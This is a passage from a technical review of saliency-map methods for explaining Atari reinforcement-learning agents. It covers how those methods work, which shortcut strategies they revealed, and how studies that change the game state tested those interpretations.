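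The map that any of these methods produces depends on settings such as the size of the blur. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that researchers often adjust such settings by hand until the maps look reasonable, which doesn't guarantee that the maps match what the network computes.

### Images that the network never met in training

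Blurring and masking are meant to remove information, but they also create a new image. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) note in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that these alterations are inconsistent with how the game draws its screens. In Pong, for example, the ball is always a sharp block, so the training frames never contain a faint smudge in its place. Because the network is trained only on frames the game can produce, its outputs on other frames may be erratic. A large change in output when the ball is blurred may therefore reflect the unfamiliar image more than the ball's importance.

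Covering part of the image with a constant colour can be worse than blurring it, because the patch adds its own edges and colours. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur for this reason, and give the example of a grey square that makes a classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. Painting over an object with the background colour avoids the visible square, but can still produce a screen that is impossible in the game, such as a Ms. Pac-Man screen without Ms. Pac-Man.

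An edited image can show a different situation from the one the experimenter intended, even if the game could produce that image. In Breakout, the ball leaves the screen when the player misses it and doesn't return until the next serve, so a network given an image without the ball may respond as if the agent had just lost a life. If the agent receives four frames at once, removing the ball from only the newest frame makes it vanish in mid-flight, while removing it from all four also removes the information about its direction and speed.

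Gradient maps don't require an altered image, but they describe how the agent's output would respond to small pixel changes, and those changes may be as unnatural as the ones perturbation methods make. A counterfactual intervention avoids this problem because it changes the game's state and the game renders the new screen.

### A worse state or a better alternative

Even a natural alteration, such as covering the score display in the earlier Seaquest example, can change every output without affecting the choice of action. This distorts the saliency scores. For example, suppose a policy network has three actions with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, which give probabilities of 63%, 23% and 14%.

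If blurring a region lowers only the first logit by 1, the policy score is ½ × 1² = 0.5, and the first action's probability falls from 63% to 38%, equal to the second's. If blurring another region lowers all three logits by 1, the score is ½ × (1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5, but the probabilities stay the same because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The second region therefore scores three times as high as the first, even though blurring it has no effect on the action probabilities.

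If the three numbers were Q-values, lowering all three would mean that the state is worse, while lowering only the first would bring its value closer to the others and might make another action the better choice. Iyer and colleagues' score for the first action is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them either. For a policy's logits, shifting all of them by the same amount doesn't mean that the state is worse and has no effect on behaviour.

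In a trained Q-network, the value of a state can be far larger than the differences between actions. Wang and colleagues found that in Seaquest, the Q-values of an agent's best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. If changing a region of the image lowered every Q-value by 0.15, or 1% of the average state value, each Q-value would shift by almost four times the average gap between the top two actions, but the agent would still make the same move. A map of a single Q-value is therefore likely to show mostly what makes the situation good or bad.

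With probabilities instead of logits, Greydanus and colleagues' formula would give scores of 0.05 and 0, which ranks the two regions correctly. They used logits because the maps were sharper. The example shows why sharpness is a poor reason to prefer a map, because some of the extra detail may come from shifts that don't affect the action.

### SARFA

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces a score called SARFA, for "specific and relevant feature attribution", to deal with this. A feature is a part of the input, such as a pixel or a chess piece. In one of the paper's chess positions, removing White's queen makes nearly every move worse, so the queen doesn't explain the program's particular choice of move. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different move better but doesn't affect the chosen one. SARFA is meant to give both pieces low scores.

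Let â be the chosen action, s the original state and s′ the altered one. The first part of the score, *specificity*, is the drop in the softmax probability of â:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â).

The second part, *relevance*, leaves out â and applies softmax to the remaining actions, before and after the change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how far the new distribution, P′, has moved from the old one, P:

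D = Σ P′(a) ln(P′(a) / P(a)), summing over every action except â.

Puri and colleagues turn D into a similarity K, which is 1 when nothing has changed and approaches 0 as D grows. The final score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either of them is low:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

SARFA = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

When only the first logit falls, Δp is 0.629 − 0.384 = 0.245. The other two actions keep their relative positions, so D is 0 and K is 1, and the score is 2 × 0.245 / 1.245 = 0.39. When all three fall, Δp is 0 and so is the score. The third row of this table adds a case like the black pawn, in which altering the region only makes the second action more attractive:

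| Effect of altering the region | Probability of the first action | Greydanus and colleagues' score | Iyer and colleagues' score | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First logit falls by 1 | 63% → 38% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 |
| All three fall by 1 | 63% → 63% | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Second logit rises by 1 | 63% → 45% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |

It is debatable whether the third region deserves a low score. Suppose the first action is "left", the second is "right", and the region contains an enemy on the right. The enemy is a good explanation of why the agent went left, even though it affects only the logit for "right". Iyer and colleagues' score misses the enemy completely, but a map of the difference between the two logits would show it.

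SARFA's relevance term is meant to lower the enemy's score, but it has almost no effect here. D is 0.09 and K is 0.92, so the score drops only from 0.303 to 0.299. With these starting logits, no alteration can bring K below 0.51, and the harmonic mean depends mainly on the smaller of its two terms, which is usually Δp. The relevance term matters more when the alternatives to the chosen action start with very different Q-values, because D can then become large.

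SARFA scores also depend on the scale of the Q-values. If two actions have Q-values of 15.04 and 15.00, softmax gives them probabilities of 51% and 49%. A perturbation that swapped the two values would reverse the agent's choice but produce a SARFA score of only 0.04. The scores may still rank regions sensibly within one frame, but comparing them across agents or games makes little sense.

SARFA needs one forward pass for each alteration it tests, and it still has the problem of unnatural images. In chess, Puri and colleagues removed pieces, which usually leaves a possible position, but on Atari they blurred the screen, as Greydanus and colleagues had done.

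### Layer-wise relevance propagation

All the methods so far estimate how an output would change if the input did. Layer-wise relevance propagation instead divides up the output itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output f(x) as a quantity of "relevance" and pass it back from layer to layer. Their conservation rule requires the total to stay the same at every layer:

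f(x) = Σ R (last hidden layer) = … = Σ R (pixels).

If unit i has activation xᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢⱼ to unit j in the next layer, it contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to that unit. Unit j's total input, including a constant called the bias, is zⱼ. The basic rule shares out unit j's relevance in proportion to the contributions, and each lower unit adds up what it receives:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ.

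For example, if a unit with relevance 2 has no bias and receives contributions of 3 and −1, the two lower units get relevance of 3 and −1, which add up to 2. When contributions nearly cancel, the shares can become very large. With contributions of 1 and −0.99 and a relevance of 1, the lower units get 100 and −99. Adding a small number to the denominator prevents this, but some relevance is then lost, in addition to what biases absorb. If the small number is 0.1, the shares are about 9.1 and −9, which add up to about 0.09 instead of 1.

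Another solution keeps only the positive contributions. This is the *z⁺ rule*, in which zᵢⱼ⁺ equals zᵢⱼ if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₕ zₕⱼ⁺) Rⱼ.

The procedure needs one forward pass and one backward pass, so it takes much less computation than blurring hundreds of spots. But it requires access to the network's weights and a suitable rule for every type of layer.

Conservation only ensures that the relevance scores sum to the network's output, which doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. Many different rules satisfy it. Bach and colleagues describe one that gives every input's score the same sign as the output, so no input could count as evidence against the prediction.

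Huber, Schiller and André adapted the method to DQN in *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They wanted maps that highlight less, because studies of how people explain things suggest that people prefer a few selected causes to a complete list. Their version uses the z⁺ rule in the fully connected layers. Between convolutional layers, each unit passes all its relevance to the one input that contributed most. They use the z⁺ rule again from the first convolutional layer to the pixels, because selecting only one input there left only a few dots on the map.

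This selection makes the map easier to read but discards information about the network. If two inputs contribute 0.51 and 0.49, the first receives all the relevance. The z⁺ rule also ignores negative contributions, which may have been important to the decision. Huber and colleagues consider the resulting lack of contradictory evidence in their maps an advantage.

For networks that split Q-values into state value and advantage, Huber and colleagues divide the relevance between the two streams in proportion to their positive parts. This keeps the total relevance equal to the Q-value, but it brings back the problem of the mixed map. If the state value is 15 and the advantage is 0.1 after subtracting the average, more than 99% of the relevance goes to the state value, so the map would show very little about why the agent preferred that action.

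A more serious weakness of the z⁺ rule is that its maps can look nearly the same whichever output they are supposed to explain. At each layer, the rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative numbers. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) proved in *When Explanations Lie* that, under fairly mild conditions, the product of a long chain of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. A rank-one matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the choice of output changes only the map's overall strength. In the image classifier VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical. An agent's maps for "left" and "right" could look alike for the same reason, though the effect may be weaker because a DQN has far fewer layers.

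The basic rule doesn't have this problem, because in a network of ReLU units it amounts to multiplying each pixel by its gradient. Guided backpropagation has a related problem, in that its maps stay the same when researchers replace the last layer's weights with random numbers. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that these modified rules align the map with the input image, which would help explain why the maps look so convincing but change so little when the weights change.

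Relevance propagation is still used for Atari agents. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose it as their main method because its maps are sharp and quick to compute. They add up the relevance of all the pixels that belong to each object, average the totals over a fixed set of 50 frames, and track the averages during training instead of interpreting single heatmaps. Since the frames never change, any change in an object's total must come from the network's weights and not from the object's size or colour. They also repeat their main results with gradient and perturbation maps, because the methods can disagree and there is no known correct map to check them against.

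## What strategies and shortcuts have saliency maps brought to light?

Saliency maps became popular because researchers used them to find strategies and flaws that are hard to spot in gameplay footage. The evidence for these findings varies a lot. In most cases, researchers only looked at the maps and interpreted what they saw. In others, they had planted a cue, so they knew the right answer, or they changed the images or the training and measured the effect.

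### Strong agents in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout

Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos of three A3C agents that had beaten human baselines, and noted whatever stood out. They did not alter the games to test their interpretations of the videos.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* describes a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. Saliency maps showed that while the agent was lining up this shot, blurring its own paddle affected its policy, but blurring anything else, even the ball, had little effect. After the shot, only the ball mattered. The researchers concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent, learning a precise series of moves that works because the ball and the opponent are fully predictable. From footage alone, they had thought the agent was luring the opponent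 to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top.

The agent's memory could also explain the map, since the method blurs only the newest frame. When the researchers shrank the memory vector by 1%, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle, though they warn that it may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Sending the ball along an unfamiliar path would help to separate an agent that remembers the ball from one that repeats fixed moves. (Later work with object-centric agents did uncover a Pong shortcut that involves the opponent.)

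In Space Invaders, the researchers couldn't tell from footage whether the agent was aiming at single aliens or spraying shots at dense groups. In the saliency video, the policy map highlighted one alien, the agent shot at it, and the value map highlighted the same alien just before the expected reward. The researchers interpreted this as aiming, which the order of events makes plausible, but they didn't count how often the agent went on to shoot the highlighted alien, or remove that alien to see whether the agent would still shoot.

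In Breakout, Greydanus and colleagues expected possible tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game. Instead, the saliency map for the agent's value estimate showed little activity until the far left of the wall lit up, and that area stayed lit for about 70 frames. They described the agent as entering a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. But the map shows what affects the agent's estimate of future points, so the highlight may not reflect a decision to dig. Atrey and colleagues later tested the tunneling interpretation by changing the game.

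Greydanus and colleagues also compared copies of each agent saved every ten million frames during training. The early maps were unfocused. Later in training, the Breakout agent's policy map concentrated on the ball and paddle, and its value map on the upper left corner. Half-trained Space Invaders agents responded mostly to the shield in front of the ship, and the researchers took this as a sign that the agents were firing without aiming.

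### Agents that play badly

The same group used saliency maps to diagnose agents that never reached human baselines. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents responded to the corridors, which change in appearance as Pac-Man eats the dots, but not to the ghosts or to Pac-Man. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they noticed that being caught by a ghost earns zero reward rather than a penalty. They suspected that the agents had therefore never learned to avoid ghosts. Retraining the agents with a penalty would have tested this.

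In Frostbite, where the player leaps between floating platforms, the map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen instead of the next platform. In Enduro, it highlighted distant mountains instead of the car ahead. The researchers called these areas distractors. However, Wang and colleagues had considered it sensible for their Enduro value map to highlight the horizon, because new cars appear there. Both interpretations could be right, since the maps came from different agents and explained different outputs. But they also show how easily a viewer who knows an agent's score can read skill or failure into a similar picture.

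### Hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues built agents that score well for the wrong reasons to test whether their saliency maps could expose them. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded a strong expert agent's most probable action, and trained new agents to imitate the expert. The "overfit" agents could do this by reading the hints. The control agents received the same training with random hints, so they had to use the game itself.

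After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, because blurring the hints affected the overfit agents. The control agents' frames also contained hint pixels, so bright dots alone don't explain the difference.

The hint experiment was also an easy test, since the hints fully revealed the answer and always appeared in the same place. A saliency map can't highlight a memorized series of moves, like the one suspected in Pong, because the series has no location on the screen. The experiment shows that the method can locate a strong cue, but it doesn't show that an agent is aiming or has decided to dig. The overfit agents also responded to the ball in some frames, and the researchers didn't scramble the hints after training to measure how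 much each cue contributed.

They then showed Breakout videos of one overfit agent and one control agent to 31 students, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy:

| | Can't tell | Overfit agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with saliency | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

With the saliency maps, the number of students who picked the control agent rose from 11 of 31 (35.5%) to 18 (58.1%), though 13 still failed to pick it. After seeing the maps, 21 students correctly said that the overfit agent relied mainly on the hints. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may have helped a little, but it can't easily explain why so many students named the hints.

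### Score displays, timers and scenery

Zahavy and colleagues suspected that Atari agents relied on a similar cue, the score display, though no one had planted it. When a Breakout player clears the wall, a second one appears, and only the score display distinguishes the new screen from the first. Each wall is worth 448 points, yet the best agents of the time scored around 450 out of a possible 896. Zahavy and colleagues thought these agents might have overfitted to the score display and so failed to treat the second wall like the first. Their gradient maps highlighted the score digits in several games, and they concluded that DQN bases its value estimates on those digits.

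They inferred this only from the maps, which were computed for the value estimate, not the choice of move. They suggested training an agent without the score pixels but did not do it. The paper contains another possible explanation for the low scores. The agent often got stuck with a few bricks left, while the ball bounced in a fixed pattern that missed them. An agent that rarely clears the first wall gets little practice on the second. Atrey and colleagues later also tested the claim about the score.

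In one Seaquest frame, Zahavy and colleagues' saliency map highlighted a diver while the agent was shooting at it, and they wrote that the agent had mistaken the diver for an enemy. The map shows only that the diver's pixels affected the output, and the idea that the agent made a mistake comes from watching it shoot.

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) drew saliency maps and also tested what they saw in them. They trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, where moving right earns reward, and made the maps with Greydanus and colleagues' method. The maps highlighted the timer at the top left and background objects such as clouds. Both are correlated with progress, because the background scrolls as Sonic runs and, in a deterministic level, a given time tends to correspond to a given place.

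Song and colleagues then trained agents that could see only the scoreboard, including the timer, and these agents still reached the target of 5,000 points on the training levels. They also trained agents on the full image with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. The average score on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation between runs of 40.

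The scoreboard alone is enough for an agent to learn the training levels, and hiding it improves performance on new ones. These results are much stronger evidence than a saliency map alone, but they come from newly trained networks, so they don't measure how much the original agents relied on the timer. The improvement was small compared with the gap between training and test scores, so the timer explains only part of the overfitting. Song and colleagues did not run similar tests for the clouds and textures.

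They call the general problem *observational overfitting*, which means relying on parts of the image that have nothing to do with how the game works. A simple case shows why training doesn't prevent it. Suppose the right action depends on a position x, and a background cue c always equals x in training. A policy that uses

αx + (1 − α)c

then behaves identically for every α, so the training reward gives no reason to prefer α = 1. On a new level where c no longer equals x, every other α gives wrong answers.

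Song and colleagues planted such cues in a simulated control task. The agent received 100 numbers that encoded the state the same way on every level, and up to about 1,000 that encoded it differently on each level. The gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs.

### Pinball, and Breakout during training

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to DQN agents in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

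One Video Pinball agent did not need the flippers, and heatmaps of its decisions gave them almost no relevance. It nudged the table to steer the ball through a scoring switch four times, which earned an extra ball, and then steered the ball back and forth through another switch indefinitely. It nudged gently enough to avoid the game's tilt penalty, but the researchers who trained it note that the same nudging would probably end the game on a real pinball table.

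The nudging is well established because it is visible in the agent's play and anyone can check it against a record of the moves. The maps were the only evidence that the agent kept track of the four passes by watching icons at the bottom of the screen. Changing the icons would have tested this claim, but Lapuschkin and colleagues ran no such test on the games. They did run one on an image classifier whose maps highlighted a copyright tag on photographs of horses. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier's answer changed to "horse".

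For Breakout, they measured how relevance shifted during training. They saved a copy of the network after each of 200 training epochs (100,000 updates each), repeated the training six times, and ran all the copies on the same recorded frames. For each object they calculated

r = (relevance on object / total relevance) × (area of frame / area of object).

An object that covers 1% of the frame and receives 5% of the relevance has a score, r, of 5. The ball's score rose first, before the networks could play well, and the paddle's rose a few epochs later. The tunnel's score began to climb after about 40 to 50 epochs and levelled off around epoch 80. Lapuschkin and colleagues interpret this as a shift to a tunnel-building strategy, and the networks started trying to build tunnels at around the same time. A smaller network that returned only three out of four balls never showed this rise in the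 tunnel's score.

These measurements are more systematic than a few selected heatmaps, but they still depend on the method. When the researchers repeated them with gradient maps of the same six networks, the tunnel didn't register, and the strongest response was around the ball instead of on it. Their rule for the bottom layer in the original measurements may explain some of the difference. A tunnel consists of black pixels, which have a value of zero and would normally receive no relevance, so the researchers used a rule that distributes relevance according to the squared weights, whatever the pixels' brightness. A first-layer filter that covers part of the tunnel can also cover neighbouring bricks, so some of the tunnel's relevance may belong to them.

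The group also saw "understanding" of the game in the heatmaps, but the agent's behaviour gave them reason to be cautious. After losing a ball late in the game, the fully trained agent sometimes kept pressing right when its paddle was already against the wall. Because the screen didn't change, the agent kept choosing the same action, and the game stalled until a random move launched a new ball.

Beylier and colleagues later combined attention profiles with behavioural tests, such as changing the colours of Breakout's bricks. They argue that the profiles alone can't establish whether the policy uses a feature.

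### Do the maps help people understand agents?

The hint-pixel survey had a known right answer and an obvious cue. Later user studies used harder tasks and found weaker benefits. Iyer and colleagues found that people could match object saliency maps to the corresponding Pac-Man scenes, but neither their study nor the next one found that saliency maps clearly helped people predict an agent's moves.

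Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 people without AI training on a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, participants guessed which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice. With the choice, one group saw saliency maps and another saw "reward bars", which split each Q-value into six parts, such as the expected reward for damaging enemies or the expected penalty for harming friends. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither.

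Afterwards, participants described how the agent worked. Those who saw both explanations did significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). Across all groups, reward bars helped significantly (p = 0.012), but saliency maps did not (p = 0.086). The two explanations seemed to reveal different things. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent changed its behaviour when close to death had seen saliency maps. All eight who noticed that it greatly overestimated the risk of harming its friends had seen reward bars. But more information could get in the way. At three decision points, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and the control group made the best.

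Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, combined saliency maps with *strategy summaries*, which are short collections of clips from an agent's games. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards and recruited 133 people online. Some participants saw typical clips. Others saw clips chosen for variety and importance, where a moment counts as important if the best action's Q-value is far above the second best. Half of each group also saw saliency maps over the clips. Participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent, and judged which of two agents played better:

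| Clips | Saliency maps | Average score for picking objects | Correct choice of better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Typical | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Showing people important clips helped much more than adding saliency maps, which made no significant difference on either task. Among people who saw important clips, the maps seemed to improve written descriptions of the agents' strategies, but this effect wasn't significant either (p = 0.088). The scoring relied on the researchers' view of the right answers, because nobody knew for certain what information the agents used.

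Part of the problem was that people found the maps hard to interpret. Participants mentioned the highlighting in fewer than a third of their explanations for their answers. In pilot studies, some people took widely spread saliency to mean that an agent was considering more information, when it hadn't yet learned what mattered. The maps also barely changed with the action they were meant to explain. A follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), kept the strategy summaries but replaced the saliency maps with reward decomposition, the method behind Anderson and colleagues' reward bars.

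## Do explanations read from saliency maps hold up when the game is changed?

Atrey and colleagues counted how often researchers who inferred a strategy from a saliency map went on to test it. Among 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods, they found 11 that used the maps to make claims about how agents play, with 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also inferred an explanation. They gave further experimental evidence for only 3 of the claims.

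*Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018) made 17 of the 46 claims and tested none of them, so it has a large effect on the total. Still, the other papers tested only 3 of their 29 claims.

Two of the three tests came from Annasamy and Sycara (2019), whose maps suggested that their agents had memorized positions. They added an extra pellet next to a path that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had taken in training, and the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of aliens upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left end, as it had in training, and failed to clear the aliens.

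Some of the other claims are too vague to test. Atrey and colleagues give the example of a diver in Seaquest that Zahavy and colleagues thought the agent had mistaken for an enemy. It is unclear what result would refute a claim about "misunderstanding", but more careful wording might make it testable. If the agent takes divers for enemies, it should fire at a diver as often as at an enemy in the same spot, and more often than at empty water.

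### Changing the game's state

Atrey and colleagues drew a causal diagram to show where a test should intervene. The game keeps a hidden state, which includes the positions of all the objects. A drawing function turns the state into pixels, the network turns the pixels into logits, and the logits determine the action, which changes the state. Saliency methods change the pixels after the game has drawn them. A viewer has to infer what the network represents from the pixels, the heatmap and the agent's moves, but many different representations could produce the same heatmap and moves.

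The paper sorts interventions by what they change:

| Kind | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changes | Same | Same | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Changes | Same | Mirroring the scene |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Changes | Moving the player somewhere else |

The term "fat-hand" comes from research on causal modelling and describes an intervention that cannot change one thing without disturbing others that matter. Blurring normally distorts the image. Atrey and colleagues recommend using semantics-preserving changes to test claims about a concept.

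Whether an intervention is concept-preserving or fat-hand depends on the concept. For example, sliding the Breakout wall sideways keeps a tunnel in it, so it preserves the concept "tunnel". But it also changes the distance from the paddle to the tunnel, so it is a fat-hand intervention if the claim is that the agent aims at tunnels within easy reach.

The original games' state is hard to edit because the emulator stores it as raw memory, without labels for the objects. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) describe rewritten versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders that a researcher can pause at any frame, edit and resume. They couldn't copy the originals exactly because Atari's source code isn't available, so they checked whether three training algorithms, with ten agents each, reached similar scores and rankings in both versions. The check worked for Breakout and Amidar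 but not for Space Invaders, because Toybox includes only that game's first level.

Atrey and colleagues also proposed a template for claims:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

To test such a claim, they change the state so that R should still apply, redraw the heatmap, and measure the average saliency in a box around each object in X. If the agent has learned R, the pattern should persist. This tests only the link between the objects and the heatmap, so testing B also requires watching what the agent does.

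### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

The first claim tested was the famous one about tunnels in Breakout. It holds that the salient bricks show the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The test used an A2C agent trained with DQN's convolutional design, and started from a frame in which the saliency map strongly highlighted the area around the tunnel.

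When Atrey and colleagues slid the wall sideways, the highlighting should have moved with the tunnel, but it weakened as the wall moved left and strengthened as it moved right. The paddle was on the right in this frame, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. The pattern was also lost when they mirrored the wall alone, or the wall, ball and paddle together. Mirroring everything keeps all the distances between them the same, so the distance to the tunnel can't explain the difference. They concluded that the highlighting depended heavily on location.

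This is good evidence against the claim that this agent recognizes tunnels wherever they appear. It doesn't directly refute the "tunneling mode" that Greydanus and colleagues described, because their agent was a different network with a memory. Atrey and colleagues also didn't measure where the agent sent the ball after the change.

Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *ToyBox*, had already done this with two PPO agents. For each brick in the wall, they removed all the others in its column, which left a tunnel that needed one more hit. They gave the agent one life and up to four minutes of game time to hit the brick, and repeated this 30 times. An agent that looks for tunnels should finish any of them quickly, but the median time ranged from 17 steps for some bricks to 400 for others. The agent trained for 10 million steps tended to send the ball to the right side, and the one trained for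 50 million tended to send it to the centre column, whatever the wall looked like.

The agents played well, with the longer-trained one averaging 777 points out of a possible 864. When Foley and colleagues launched the ball at unfamiliar angles, that agent could usually return it. The exceptions were horizontal launches, where the ball never reaches the paddle or the bricks, and some vertical launches, where the agent hit the ball straight up and down the middle without making progress. So the agent had learned something fairly general about hitting the ball, but not about tunnels.

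### Altering the score in Amidar

In Amidar, the heatmaps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues turned this into the claim that the agent uses the score to guide its movement around the board, and so follows similar paths in each game. This is plausible because Amidar is deterministic, and on a familiar route the score shows how far the player has got.

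They changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 runs. Play got worse to varying degrees, usually because the agent died early. The saliency of the score barely changed. They then calculated how well the change in reward at each step correlated with the change in saliency:

| Change to the displayed score | Object masking | Blurring | Gradients |
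|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 each step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Even the largest correlation for object masking, 0.274, means that the change in saliency accounts for less than 8% of the variation in the change in reward. Atrey and colleagues write that these correlations were insignificant for all but one intervention, but in their table of p-values only the fixed score is insignificant. The discrepancy matters little, because the p-values match a calculation that treats all 1,000 steps as independent, and consecutive steps of a game are not. The study also counted runs that ended early as having zero saliency from then on, which could create some correlation by itself.

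The experiment partly supports the heatmaps. They indicated that the score display affects the agent, and changing the display did affect it. Zahavy and colleagues had suspected the same of DQN but never tested it. The heatmaps couldn't show how the agent uses the score, or whether the display helped or hurt the agent.

The saliency of a score display can stay the same while the agent's choice goes from good to fatal. Suppose a network raises the logit for "left" by 1 when the display shows 50, and the logit for "right" by 1 when it shows 70. Covering the digits changes one logit by 1 in either case, so the display is equally salient. But if the true score is 50 and someone changes the display to 70, the agent may move right and hit an enemy.

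### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues' last claim came from an impression that enemies light up when they get close to the player. It would follow that the agent has learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. They measured the distance and saliency of each of the five enemies over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. Then they moved salient enemies closer or further away and measured saliency again. If closer enemies are more salient, the correlations should be negative:

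| Enemy | Object masking, ordinary play | Object masking, enemy moved | Blurring, ordinary play | Blurring, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

(For enemy 2, the paper prints −0.298 under object masking in ordinary play, but its p-value of 0.35 fits −0.03, so the printed figure is probably a misprint.)

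The researchers concluded that distance and saliency were unrelated even in ordinary play, and that people had imagined the pattern. That fairly describes the object-masking maps, except for enemy 4, but not the blurring maps, where all five correlations are negative. The correlations are modest, but someone watching those maps could have noticed a real tendency.

The tendency mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies themselves, which suggests that distance wasn't the cause. In a deterministic game, an enemy tends to be close at particular times and places, and the network may respond to those. The researchers took fewer measurements with the moved enemies, though, so this evidence is weaker. For gradient maps, the paper lists the slope, correlation and p-value as exactly 0 for every moved enemy. A correlation of 0 can't have a p-value of 0, so the measurement seems more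 likely to have failed than to have found no relationship.

The heatmaps also aren't enough to determine whether the agent avoids enemies. Tosch and colleagues tested this by replacing Amidar's usual enemies, which follow fixed loops, with enemies that turned at random, followed a different rule, or chased the player on sight. They also disabled the jump button, which lets the player get past enemies. Without jumping, the agent did about as well as before against the usual loops but died quickly against every other kind of movement. They concluded that agents may have memorized the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid enemies. An agent that knows where enemies will be has little need to check how far away they are, so an accurate map might show only a weak link between distance and saliency.

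### Was the map wrong, or the interpretation?

Atrey and colleagues' test assumes that a learned policy should treat equivalent situations alike, so the heatmap's pattern should survive a semantics-preserving change. A good player would treat them alike, but a trained network may not. DQN's convolutional filters respond to a gap in the wall the same way wherever it is, but the 512-unit layer after them has separate weights for every position, so nothing forces the network to treat a gap on the left like a gap on the right. If the network has learned to respond only to a gap on one side, covering that gap changes the output and covering a gap elsewhere doesn't. A heatmap that fades when the gap moves away from that side would then correctly show what the network responds to.

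There is direct evidence that such networks can be this narrow. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DQN agent on Amidar and then filled in a single line segment before the game began. This puts the player slightly closer to finishing the level, but the agent earned about a tenth of its usual reward. In many altered games, it mostly stood still. The altered games were playable, since an agent trained on boards with filled-in segments reached 77% of the normal reward. (*Toybox* and this study test a few games; *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents on simplified versions of a wider set.)

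Witty and colleagues also looked at the network's last hidden layer, where the altered games that the agent played worst produced activations far from any in training. An agent given more varied experience, by starting each training game with 50 random moves, did better than the standard agent in every condition and scored almost twice as much in some. So whether a heatmap's pattern still holds after the game is changed may depend more on how the agent was trained than on the saliency method.

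To tell a bad map from a bad interpretation, researchers need to look at both the heatmap and the behaviour after the change. For the tunnel, there are four possible results:

| Does the highlighting follow the tunnel? | Does the agent aim at the moved tunnel? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
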